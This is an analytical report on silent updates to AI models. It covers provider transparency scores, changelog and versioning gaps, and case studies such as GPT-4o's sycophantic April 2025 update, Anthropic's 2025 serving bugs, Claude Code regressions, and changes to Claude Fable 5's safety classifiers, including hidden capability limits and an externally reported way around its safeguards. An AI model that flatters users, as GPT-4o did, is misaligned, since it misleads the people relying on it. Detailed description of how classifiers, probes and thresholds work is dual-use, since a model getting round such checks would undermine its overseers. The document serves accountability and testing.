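The nine providers scored between 8 and 23 points out of 37, with an average of 16.4. Since there are only 29 questions, some must be worth more than one point. Two providers had no chatbot that the chatbot questions could apply to, so Abraham and Bucknall calculated those providers' percentages from a lower maximum.

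The total score is a poor guide to whether a provider discloses its updates, because a company also earns credit for practices such as letting users set a random seed, which has no bearing on whether it announces a new classifier. The individual answers about versions and changelogs are more useful for investigating a suspected silent update.

One person scored all the companies. An independent audit then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but no second rater scored the companies independently. The two raters for Wan and colleagues' index disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgements, or 10.6%. At the same rate, a second rater would dispute about 27 of the scorecard's answers, or three per provider. That could easily change the order of companies with similar scores, such as Cohere and OpenAI, but it would not overturn a finding that all nine providers lack something.

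A low score does not show that a company keeps poor internal records. Abraham and Bucknall also could not check everything directly, because Meta's API was in preview or behind a waiting list for parts of the study. They relied on its documentation where they could and otherwise recorded the answer as unknown.

The scores may also be outdated, because many of the documents date from May 2026 or earlier and a provider may have improved its changelog since then. The accompanying spreadsheet gives the evidence, source and access date for each score, so readers can check whether it is still correct.

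### Four places where the record breaks down

One of the four failure modes Abraham and Bucknall describe is that a model name can stay the same while the model behind it changes, as happened with deepseek-chat. All nine providers put some version information in their model names, but only five document a way to pin an exact version, and only two state which version each alias currently points to. A developer who uses an alias from one of the other seven may be unable to get past the first step of the search.

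Changelogs also cover changes in behaviour less well than launches and prices. Eight of the nine providers have a changelog. Abraham and Bucknall write that four document behaviour changes for particular versions, but their score beside that sentence is three out of nine. Either way, fewer than half of the nine do so. Only two flag changes relevant to safety, such as a model refusing more requests.

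The provider of the chatbot that began refusing dose questions probably has a changelog, which may have dozens of entries for that month. If the provider normally records only new models and prices, the lack of an entry about the filter is no evidence that the filter stayed the same. Only two providers publish their changelogs in a form that software can read, which would let outsiders save each entry automatically and notice later edits.

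The chatbot and the API can also differ. Seven providers run both, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. Abraham and Bucknall did not count a model family name as disclosure. Only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its developer changelog. The API's changelog would therefore have been an unreliable place to look for an explanation when Grok 4's answers changed on the website but not through the API in November 2025.

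OpenAI's alias chat-latest partly links the two, but an alias does not identify a fixed version that someone could return to later.

The remaining failure is that safety evaluations are not tied to the versions people use. The nine providers' results on this subject were as follows:

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Repeats and republishes evaluations after major updates | 6 |
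| Describes safety differences between successive versions | 6 |
| Describes safety differences between models released together | 6 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders trace an API answer to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Most of the companies do serious safety testing. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the model's refusal rate and safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting. But these results are hard to connect to the system that answers a request today.

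A good changelog does not guarantee good safety reporting. DeepSeek gave every release of deepseek-chat a version and a date, yet it met none of the seven conditions in the table. Its users can look up when the model changed, but the changelog does not lead them to a safety evaluation of the new version. Mistral also met none of the conditions, while Anthropic met five, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met four each.

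### From the model in use to its safety evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall borrow the term "chain of custody" from criminal investigations to describe a publicly checkable link between a safety evaluation and the model version now being served. They looked for a connection between the identifier the API returns, the snapshot the provider evaluated, and the content policy that applied to it. They found no complete chain at any of the nine providers.

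#### GPT-5

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study. OpenAI published a 40-page system card with safety scores for several variants by type of harmful content. Suppose a hospital uses the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 and wants to know which scores apply to that snapshot.

The hospital has an exact identifier, which a ChatGPT user would not have. But in the system card, OpenAI calls the models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which Abraham and Bucknall describe as family names for deployments that changed over time. OpenAI does not state in the card which dated snapshot it tested, so the hospital cannot be certain which published scores, if any, came from its model.

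The hospital could guess from the dates. If OpenAI has released only one snapshot, the guess may be quite good. It becomes less reliable with each new snapshot, and it assumes that OpenAI did not adjust the model between the tests and the release. OpenAI could make the guess unnecessary by adding one sentence to the system card.

Even that sentence would not show that the hospital receives the system OpenAI tested. The classifiers or the system prompt may have changed since, and the hospital has no way to check the weights. OpenAI's terms on competing products might also discourage some outsiders from running comparison tests.

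OpenAI's usage policies, like those of the other providers in the study, apply to the whole service rather than to individual models, so an outsider also cannot tell which revision applied when OpenAI ran the tests, or whether the same one applies now. A separate policy for each model seems unnecessary, though. If the provider kept dated copies of its policy and gave the dates of its tests, readers could match the two.

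#### Anthropic's partial exception

Anthropic comes closest to identifying the version it tested. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. The API name claude-opus-4-7 refers to one fixed set of weights, so a customer can match the name in a request to the name in the system card.

Some of the results still do not describe that snapshot. For certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. If three snapshots scored 31%, 38% and 35% on a test and the company released the third, it would publish 38%. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to decide whether a model is safe to release, but an outsider who measures 35% cannot tell whether the model has changed or the published figure came from another snapshot.

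The matching name also covers only the weights, so a test of how well the whole system refuses dangerous requests could go out of date without the name claude-opus-4-7 changing.

Anthropic's zero on whether outsiders can use public information to match the API model to a published evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. For Claude Opus 4.7 they arguably can, since the names match and Anthropic has stated which snapshot it tested. But Abraham and Bucknall also require a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind an API answer are the ones Anthropic tested, and nobody outside the company can do that.

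A provider could meet the weaker of these two standards this week by adding identifiers to its system cards, but meeting the stronger one would require hardware attestation that covered the whole system.

### The same model on different hosts

The search is harder when several companies host the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts retire the same model on different dates, in addition to the differences in filtering and precision described earlier.

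This can leave customers with outdated information. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 on 15 September 2025, and Bedrock's date for the same model was 19 August 2026, 338 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice explaining why Cohere's and Bedrock's dates differed.

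A longer retirement period is not a silent update, because the model need not change. But a Bedrock customer who read Cohere's documentation in early 2026 would have learned that the model had been retired, even though their own requests to it still worked. If the model's behaviour changed during those months, the customer would have had to look for an announcement from Amazon rather than in Cohere's changelog, because Amazon ran the service.

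Hosts can also replace a model automatically. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Groq moves requests for older Llama models to newer ones and mentions this policy in its release notes. Customers can learn from this general warning that changes will happen, but not the version and date of any one change, so each move still needs its own entry.

A developer's safety report may therefore not fully apply to a hosted copy. To rely on it, a customer would need to know whether the host serves the same snapshot, at what precision, and with which filters. The developer may not know these details, so the host has to provide them.

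### Quantization notices and content hashes

Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI discloses the number format of individual models, with labels such as BF16, which uses 16 bits for each number, and INT8, which uses eight. Replicate is the only company in the study that identifies each deployment by a content hash.

Abraham and Bucknall take these examples as evidence that other companies could disclose more if they chose to. The argument is strong for quantization, because a host must know the number format to run the model, and publishing a label such as "INT8" takes almost no effort. A host might still prefer not to publish it, because customers could take a lower number as a sign of lower quality.

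However, a format label describes only a model's current state, and a user also needs to know when that state changed. Suppose a host switches a model from 16 bits to eight on 2 May and updates the label the same day. A user who checks the page on 3 May sees "INT8" and has no reason to think it was different two days earlier. The user could find out only if the host dated the change or an archive held copies of the page from before and after it. Without a dated notice, the switch could be a silent update even though the label was always correct.

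Replicate keeps old deployments available under their hashes, so a tester who suspects a change can send the same 500 questions to the old and new versions on the same day. This is usually impossible with a closed model.

Abraham and Bucknall treat a matching hash as proof that two deployments are identical, but a dishonest host could keep returning the old hash while running different files. To rule that out, a customer would need to know that:

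- the hash really belongs to the files in question, which anyone with a copy of the files can check by calculating it again;
- the server runs those files, which requires something like the hardware attestation described earlier;
- the safety evaluation used the same files, which requires the evaluator to publish the hash with the results.

Someone who downloads an open model's files and recalculates the hash has therefore checked only the first of these. They cannot do this check for a closed model.

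A hash reported by the host is still useful because it turns a vague promise that a model is stable into a precise claim that someone can later show to be false. If black-box tests find a clear difference while the hash stays the same, the tester can ask the host to explain it. The host may have a good answer, since a filter outside the hashed files could have changed or different hardware could have altered the calculations, but it can no longer say that it released a new version and forgot to mention it.

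Replicate's system may also be harder to copy for a provider that serves one model on thousands of machines. The provider may use different software builds on different chips and replace them often, and each build has its own hash. It could publish one hash for the weights and a dated list for everything else, so customers could see whether a new build also came with new weights.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

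The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from training data to use by governments. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The companies averaged 69% on the eight indicators about how they release and distribute models, one of the best results in the index, and all 13 had a changelog. They averaged only 25% on data about how people use their models and 29% on the models' effects. When the index describes companies as opaque about what happens after deployment, it mainly refers to use and effects, so this is poor evidence that they hide updates.

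The high score for releases does not show that providers disclose updates well either, because the changelog indicator only measures whether a changelog exists. The Silent Updates Scorecard uses almost the same test and gets a similar result, with eight of nine providers passing. But only three or four have a changelog that describes changes in behaviour. The two studies are therefore consistent, and they appear to disagree because one requires more of a changelog than the other.

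The index also covers whether a company has published rules for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues list six companies that have not: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. General rules and individual notices need separate checks. DeepSeek dated every release of deepseek-chat without publishing such rules, and a company with clear rules can still leave out an entry.

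Disclosure of quantization looks more common in the index than in the scorecard. The index's other published figures imply that about seven of the 13 companies disclosed the precision of the models they serve, compared with one of seven hosts in the scorecard. However, the two samples differ, and seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index. Those reports could include facts missing from the companies' ordinary documentation, which a customer who read only the documentation might never see.

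Companies could also respond to their draft scores in the index. They clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Asking a provider can thus uncover a notice that a search missed, or prompt the provider to publish one. If the provider publishes the notice only after being asked, a tester should record the dates of both the question and the notice.

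In its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) recommended semantic versioning, a software convention in which a version number such as 2.1.3 indicates how large each change is. It also recommended giving users around three months' notice before withdrawing a model. Customers could see from such a version number that something had changed, but they would still need a date to know which of their earlier tests the change affected.

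At least one company has since disclosed less. In 2024, Amazon said that new versions of its Titan models might perform differently, and that it would notify customers and give them time to move from the old version. In 2025, Amazon told Wan and colleagues that it does not publicly disclose its versioning rules for its newer Nova models, and pointed to labels on Bedrock that show each model's lifecycle stage. Customers can use these labels to see whether a model will soon become unavailable, but not whether it changed last week.

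## Changes explained only after users noticed them

Providers sometimes post a public notice of a change only weeks later, after users have complained. The notice may give the right version and date, but people who tested the system in the meantime could not have read it.

### Late explanations and undiscovered faults

Abraham and Bucknall set no deadline for explaining a change in either wording of their definition. Read literally, both wordings would let a provider turn a silent update into an ordinary one by explaining it years later.

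The definition is more useful when applied day by day. Suppose a provider tightens a filter on 2 May and publishes the version and the date on 6 June. The update was silent for 35 days. A hospital that tested the chatbot on 20 May could not have known that the filter had changed, but from 6 June it can work out which of its results to repeat. Under the wording in the text, any public explanation that matches the change ends the silence, but under the wording in the table, an explanation without a version or a date does not.

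A fault that the provider hasn't discovered can also be a silent update under both wordings, because neither depends on what the provider knew. The fault must have appeared after launch, though, because otherwise nothing changed.

Providers usually know when they have changed a system, even if they don't know that the change caused a fault. On 29 August 2025, for example, Anthropic adjusted how it spread requests across its servers, unaware that this would send more of them to the wrong servers. It could have logged the adjustment publicly that day. It therefore matters when the reporting window that Abraham and Bucknall propose for component changes opens. A provider can meet a deadline counted from the change itself without knowing about the fault, but if the window opens only when the provider discovers the fault, that may be weeks later.

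### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout and lists the update in its release notes |
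| 26–27 April | OpenAI follows user feedback and internal signals, decides that something is wrong, and edits the system prompt late on the second night |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

The first explanation came five days after the rollout began, and the detailed one came after eight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced the update on 25 April in a post that Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduces. While the rollout was still under way, The Decoder reported his admission that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery.

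OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covered the update promptly, in an entry for 25 April that lists better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later conceded that these notes had too little information, and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The update also lacked a version identifier. "GPT-4o" is a family name, and OpenAI identified the faulty build only by its date. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, refers to "last week's" update. On a strict reading of the table wording, the update is still silent today. In practice, the date is usually enough to tell which build a user had, because ChatGPT users who chose GPT-4o got whichever build was live. The exception is the days when OpenAI was moving users from one build to the other.

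The main change was in the model layer. OpenAI had retrained the model with several adjustments, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had some warning. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the few users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the model. It had not measured the fault, but a more cautious company might have followed up on the testers' concerns.

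As part of the repair, OpenAI introduced a new system prompt on 27 April. The release notes have no entry for this change, which OpenAI described in its post five days later. Someone who tested ChatGPT every day that week could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the new instructions after restoring the old model.

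Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" in his blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the much fuller explanation of 2 May.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the hardware and software that run its Claude models. The faults overlapped in time, and Anthropic disclosed them piecemeal.

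| Fault | Began | Models affected | First notice to name the model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 9 September | 35 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 29 August | 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Sonnet 4 | 17 September | 23 |
| Faulty selection of words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 | 9 September | 14 or 15 |
| Faulty selection of words | 25 or 26 August | Opus 3 (probable) | 12 September | 17 or 18 |

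The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after the adjustment of 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault, a wrong setting on one type of chip, occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer or make obvious errors in code.

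The history of the third bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround for software that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

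Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure. They fit best in the system layer, although Abraham and Bucknall's list for that layer doesn't include server settings or the software that picks tokens.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

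The first notice appeared on 29 August, according to a copy in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). In it, Anthropic named Opus 4.1, attributed the problem to a rollout of its serving software, and gave the start and end times to the nearest half hour. The notice was four days late but good by the standard of the table wording. However, it did not cover the routing fault in Sonnet 4, which was getting worse that same day, so a reader could easily have concluded that the trouble was over.

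The second round of notices, in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), covered Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic gave the models and dates but described the causes only as bugs. It did not name the routing error until 17 September, 43 days after the error began. The notice of 9 September gave 4 September as the end of the Sonnet 4 problem. According to the postmortem, Anthropic only began deploying the fix that day. The rollout was complete by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Google's, and by 18 September on Amazon's. A researcher who relied on the notice and resumed testing on 10 September might still have had requests sent to the wrong server.

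### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In spring 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the tool.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days from the change to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 50 |
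| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 28 |
| System prompt told the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 7 |

All three changes belong to the system layer. The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Anthropic names the software versions that fixed the bug and made the last reversal, but not those that introduced the changes.

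The first change deliberately traded some answer quality for speed. With more reasoning, the model gave better answers but sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic explained this at the time in a message inside the tool. If every user could read that message, the change was public from the start, and the 50 days were only the wait for a written account that outsiders can consult. The message satisfied the table's wording only if it or Claude Code's changelog gave a version and a date.

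The second change was supposed to make Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every turn, so the model kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored copies that reduce the processing needed for repeated requests.

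The third change added two sentences to the system prompt, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and one test showed that the added sentences lowered performance by 3%.

Anthropic does not say that it announced the second and third changes when it made them. A tester should check Claude Code's changelog before calling them silent for 28 and seven days respectively. The repairs, which Anthropic made between 3 and 16 days before the post, need the same check. A programmer who compared Claude Code on 6 April and 8 April was comparing two different default settings.

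### What users' complaints can establish

In all three cases, users helped expose a problem that the company's tests had missed. In its post on Claude Code, Anthropic credits people who sent feedback from inside the tool or published specific, reproducible examples. Complaints are therefore good evidence that something deserves investigation, but much weaker evidence of what changed, when, and why.

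A fault can affect some users much more than others. In August 2025 a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The Claude Code complaints also varied because each change affected different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Contradictory reports make it hard to tell how many faults there are, but they do not show that the complaints are imaginary.

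Chance variation in a model's output can also look like a decline in quality. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a programmers' discussion of Anthropic's post, one user describes asking Claude to redo a planning task with the same model settings. The next few results were far worse than the original, and then one was about as good. Someone who had stopped after the second attempt might have reported that the model had declined.

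Users may also correctly notice a change in a product but blame the wrong component. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints about Claude Code had a real basis but the models were not to blame. Anthropic reports that the three changes did not affect its API, so a black-box test of the same models through the API would have found no change, and a tester could have wrongly dismissed the complaints.

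Waiting time is similarly ambiguous. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of the "Heavy" setting saw thinking times fall from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15 on similar tasks, and could not tell whether the model was running faster or reasoning less. OpenAI made both kinds of change to GPT-5.2 in early 2026, but neither clearly explains the drop. The company did not list Heavy among the settings where it had reduced reasoning, and its 40% speed-up would cut 30 minutes only to about 21.

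User complaints are weakest as evidence of a company's motives. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a user suspected that Anthropic had deliberately made its models worse to cope with demand, partly because the company had tightened its usage limits on 28 August. But Anthropic also deployed new software and adjusted its load balancing that week, so the timing fits several explanations. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand. Its detailed account of the bugs supports the denial, though outsiders cannot check that account against the servers. The same user insisted that Opus 4.1 was still performing badly in September, but Anthropic's postmortem describes no fault in that model after 28 August.

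Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the August fault was notable because reports of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. He gives no examples, and such reports are hard to disprove, because unchanged weights don't rule out a change elsewhere in the system.

A slow response can also damage users' trust. Fortune (2026) quoted customers who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies about Claude Code, and one who did not trust that the company had found every fault. An executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

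### What the companies promised afterwards

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for tracing complaints. It did not promise to announce changes. Seven months later, it reported that its evaluations had at first failed to reproduce new problems in Claude Code. The earlier promise concerned the servers and the new faults were in the tool, so this doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise.

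In April 2026 Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, to introduce risky changes gradually, and to explain product decisions through a new account on X and in discussions on GitHub. Outsiders cannot observe the tests. The promise to explain decisions is too vague to check, because Anthropic did not commit to publishing a version and a date for each change. Anthropic can date faults precisely. *Incident History*, an unofficial copy of its status log, gives the start and end, to the minute, of a fault on 22–23 April 2026 that lowered the quality of some answers in fixed formats.

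OpenAI made the firmer promise. On 2 May 2025 OpenAI undertook to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. Its release notes allow a partial check:

- On 12 May 2025 OpenAI listed a small change to GPT-4o's instructions about creating images. In 2026 it gave dated entries to a friendlier default personality and to a reduction in teasing phrases at the end of answers. These are the subtle changes it had promised to announce.
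- On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had released that version less than a week before, and the notes have no entry for the release.
- On 10 January 2026 it reduced two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 on purpose and a third by mistake. The explanation is in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later.
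- A voice update of June 2025 came with a list of known limitations. Most of the later entries for small updates have none.

OpenAI has thus kept the promise often but not reliably. The January change is the clearest lapse because only part of it was accidental, and OpenAI knew about the other two reductions on the day it made them. That judgement might be too harsh if OpenAI posted the January item earlier and later moved it under the February heading, which an archived copy of the notes could show. OpenAI may also have announced changes missing from the model notes in its separate *ChatGPT release notes*.

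## Changes to safety classifiers

Abraham and Bucknall point out that a change to a safety classifier can be a silent update even if the main model's weights stay the same. The best-documented classifier changes are those to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The company had announced at least four changes to its safeguards by 1 September.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. At launch, Anthropic explained that the two models differ in their safeguards, and that this is why they have different names. But it kept the name "Fable 5" when it later changed those safeguards.

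Safeguards can also affect test scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task. Some of the gap could be chance. But the 84.3% is Fable 5's score with the classifiers it had in June, and a stricter or looser classifier could change that score even if the weights stayed the same.

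### Four ways to change a classifier

A provider can change a safety classifier's rules. Anthropic, for example, writes a "constitution" for its classifiers that lists what to allow and what to block. If the rules block all questions about poisons and the provider adds an exception for first aid, users can get first-aid answers that were blocked before.

A developer can also change the training data. A classifier learns to apply the rules from examples, so new examples can alter its decisions even if the rules stay the same. To train Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, created variations that resembled the attacks it worried about most, and added more attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

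The third way is to move the threshold, the score at which the classifier acts. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The classifier catches 99 of the dangerous requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. If the provider raises the threshold so that only 0.2% of harmless requests are flagged, about 8,000 more of them get through each day, but the classifier might catch only 95 of the dangerous ones.

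The provider can also change what happens when the classifier flags a request. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 normally goes to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can set up a fallback.

The model that receives flagged requests can change too. At launch, it was Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5, though its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Someone with a flagged biology question could get a different answer even if Fable 5 and its classifier had not changed. Anthropic had said in the system card that flagged requests would go to the most recent Opus model, so a careful reader could have expected the switch for biology but not the exception for cybersecurity.

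Some safeguards have several stages, and the provider can change each one separately. For cybersecurity, a small detector called a probe first screens all requests by reading numbers the main model calculates as it works. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and blocking depends on both results. Making the probe more sensitive would send more conversations to the second stage, even if that stage stayed the same.

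### A single decision is not a change

The notice a user sees after a fallback covers only that decision. If a user's first fallback comes on 2 July, the classifier may be new, or the user may have asked a new kind of question.

An unchanged classifier can also treat the same question differently on different days. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files, stored memories and search results. A question that passed yesterday may trigger a fallback today if the search results now include a detailed account of a cyberattack.

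A classifier can also intervene at different points in a task. In one cybersecurity test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A user whose task stops at turn 27 may wrongly suspect that the provider has just changed something.

A record of many decisions is better evidence than a single decision. The API returns a category with each block, so a company can count blocks by subject and by week. Suppose a clinic sends 2,000 similar questions a week, and biology blocks fall from about 300 to 45. That drop is far too large to be chance, so the clinic can search for a notice from that week. It should compare only results from the same service and settings, because app users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

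### The hidden limits at launch

At launch, users got no notice when one of Fable 5's safeguards took effect. The safeguard made its answers less effective when requests concerned developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. According to the original system card, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), these limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

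Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a certain direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the provider can switch on for particular requests.

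The third method keeps the main weights fixed but also passes flagged requests through additional weights. Such methods can have side effects. For example, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the system card.

The limits were not a silent update under either of Abraham and Bucknall's definitions. Fable 5 had them from its first day, so they did not change an earlier version of it. Anthropic also disclosed them in a dated public document that named the model, though it hid from users each individual decision to weaken an answer. Adding the same limits a month after launch without notice would have been a silent update.

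If the deployed system was Anthropic's chatbot, which existed long before Fable 5, then adding a model with hidden limits did change the system. The change was still not silent, because Anthropic disclosed it.

A better criticism is that the disclosure was hard to find in the 319-page system card. In the much shorter launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and promised to tell users whenever these caused a fallback, but did not mention the hidden limits. Anthropic also claimed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. But the hidden limits never caused a fallback, so the 95% figure would have included sessions with weakened answers.

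The disclosure still let outsiders learn of the limits. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics were discussing the paragraph within hours of the release.

### Finding a limit that affects 0.03% of requests

Without that paragraph, outsiders would have had great difficulty finding the limits. If each random request has a 0.0003 chance of being affected, the chance that n requests include at least one affected request is

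1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, n must be

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

or about 10,000 requests. A test with 500 random requests would have only a 14% chance of including one. At Fable 5's launch price, 10,000 requests with 500 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output would cost $550.

This calculation assumes that the tester's requests resemble Fable 5's traffic as a whole. A tester who asks about recipes and holidays might never trigger the limits, because the limits mostly affected a few organisations. Suppose 0.1% of organisations received all the weakened answers. The limits affected 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all requests, but 1% if they sent 3%.

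The tester also has to recognise when a safeguard has affected an answer. A single notice of a visible fallback shows that the safeguard exists, but a hidden limit produces only a worse answer, which could also be an ordinary mistake.

The tester could instead look for a drop in average quality. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of tasks, but the limits reduce this to 40% for the affected ones. The overall success rate then falls by

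0.0003 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.00012

or 0.012 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 174 million tasks with the limits and as many without them. At the same cost per request, each set would cost about $9.6 million.

The test is far easier if the tester knows which subject triggers the limits. If the tester asked only questions on that subject that triggered them, about two dozen answers with the limits and two dozen without would be enough to detect the same fall from 80% to 40%. But the public never had a version of Fable 5 that answered such questions without the limits, so the tester could only compare Fable 5 with other models.

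### Making the limits visible

Anthropic reversed its decision on 10 June, a day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week", and that the API would return a reason for each refusal (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and added a dated changelog entry describing the new behaviour.

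This change to a deployed system was not silent in practice, because Anthropic announced it publicly and named the model. The date it took effect is less clear, because Anthropic was introducing the change gradually and part of the API update was due a few days later. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users after the US government imposed export controls on the model. The hidden limits therefore lasted about three days at most, but someone who tested Fable 5 on 11 June cannot tell from the announcement which safeguard was active.

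The announcement also included no new estimate of how many requests the safeguard would affect. The number may have risen, because Anthropic had argued that hidden safeguards could be narrower than visible ones. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

Anthropic also removed the 0.03% estimate when it rewrote the system card's passage on these safeguards, so readers now need an older copy or a quotation to find the figure. A short description of the first version remains in the chapter on the model's welfare.

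### The new cybersecurity classifier

The next change came after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, announced a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

This notice named the model and made the effective date fairly clear. Since nobody could use Fable 5 in the second half of June, results from before the suspension come from the old classifier and results from 1 July onwards come from the new one. Anthropic restored access through other cloud companies separately, so their customers need to know when their own service returned.

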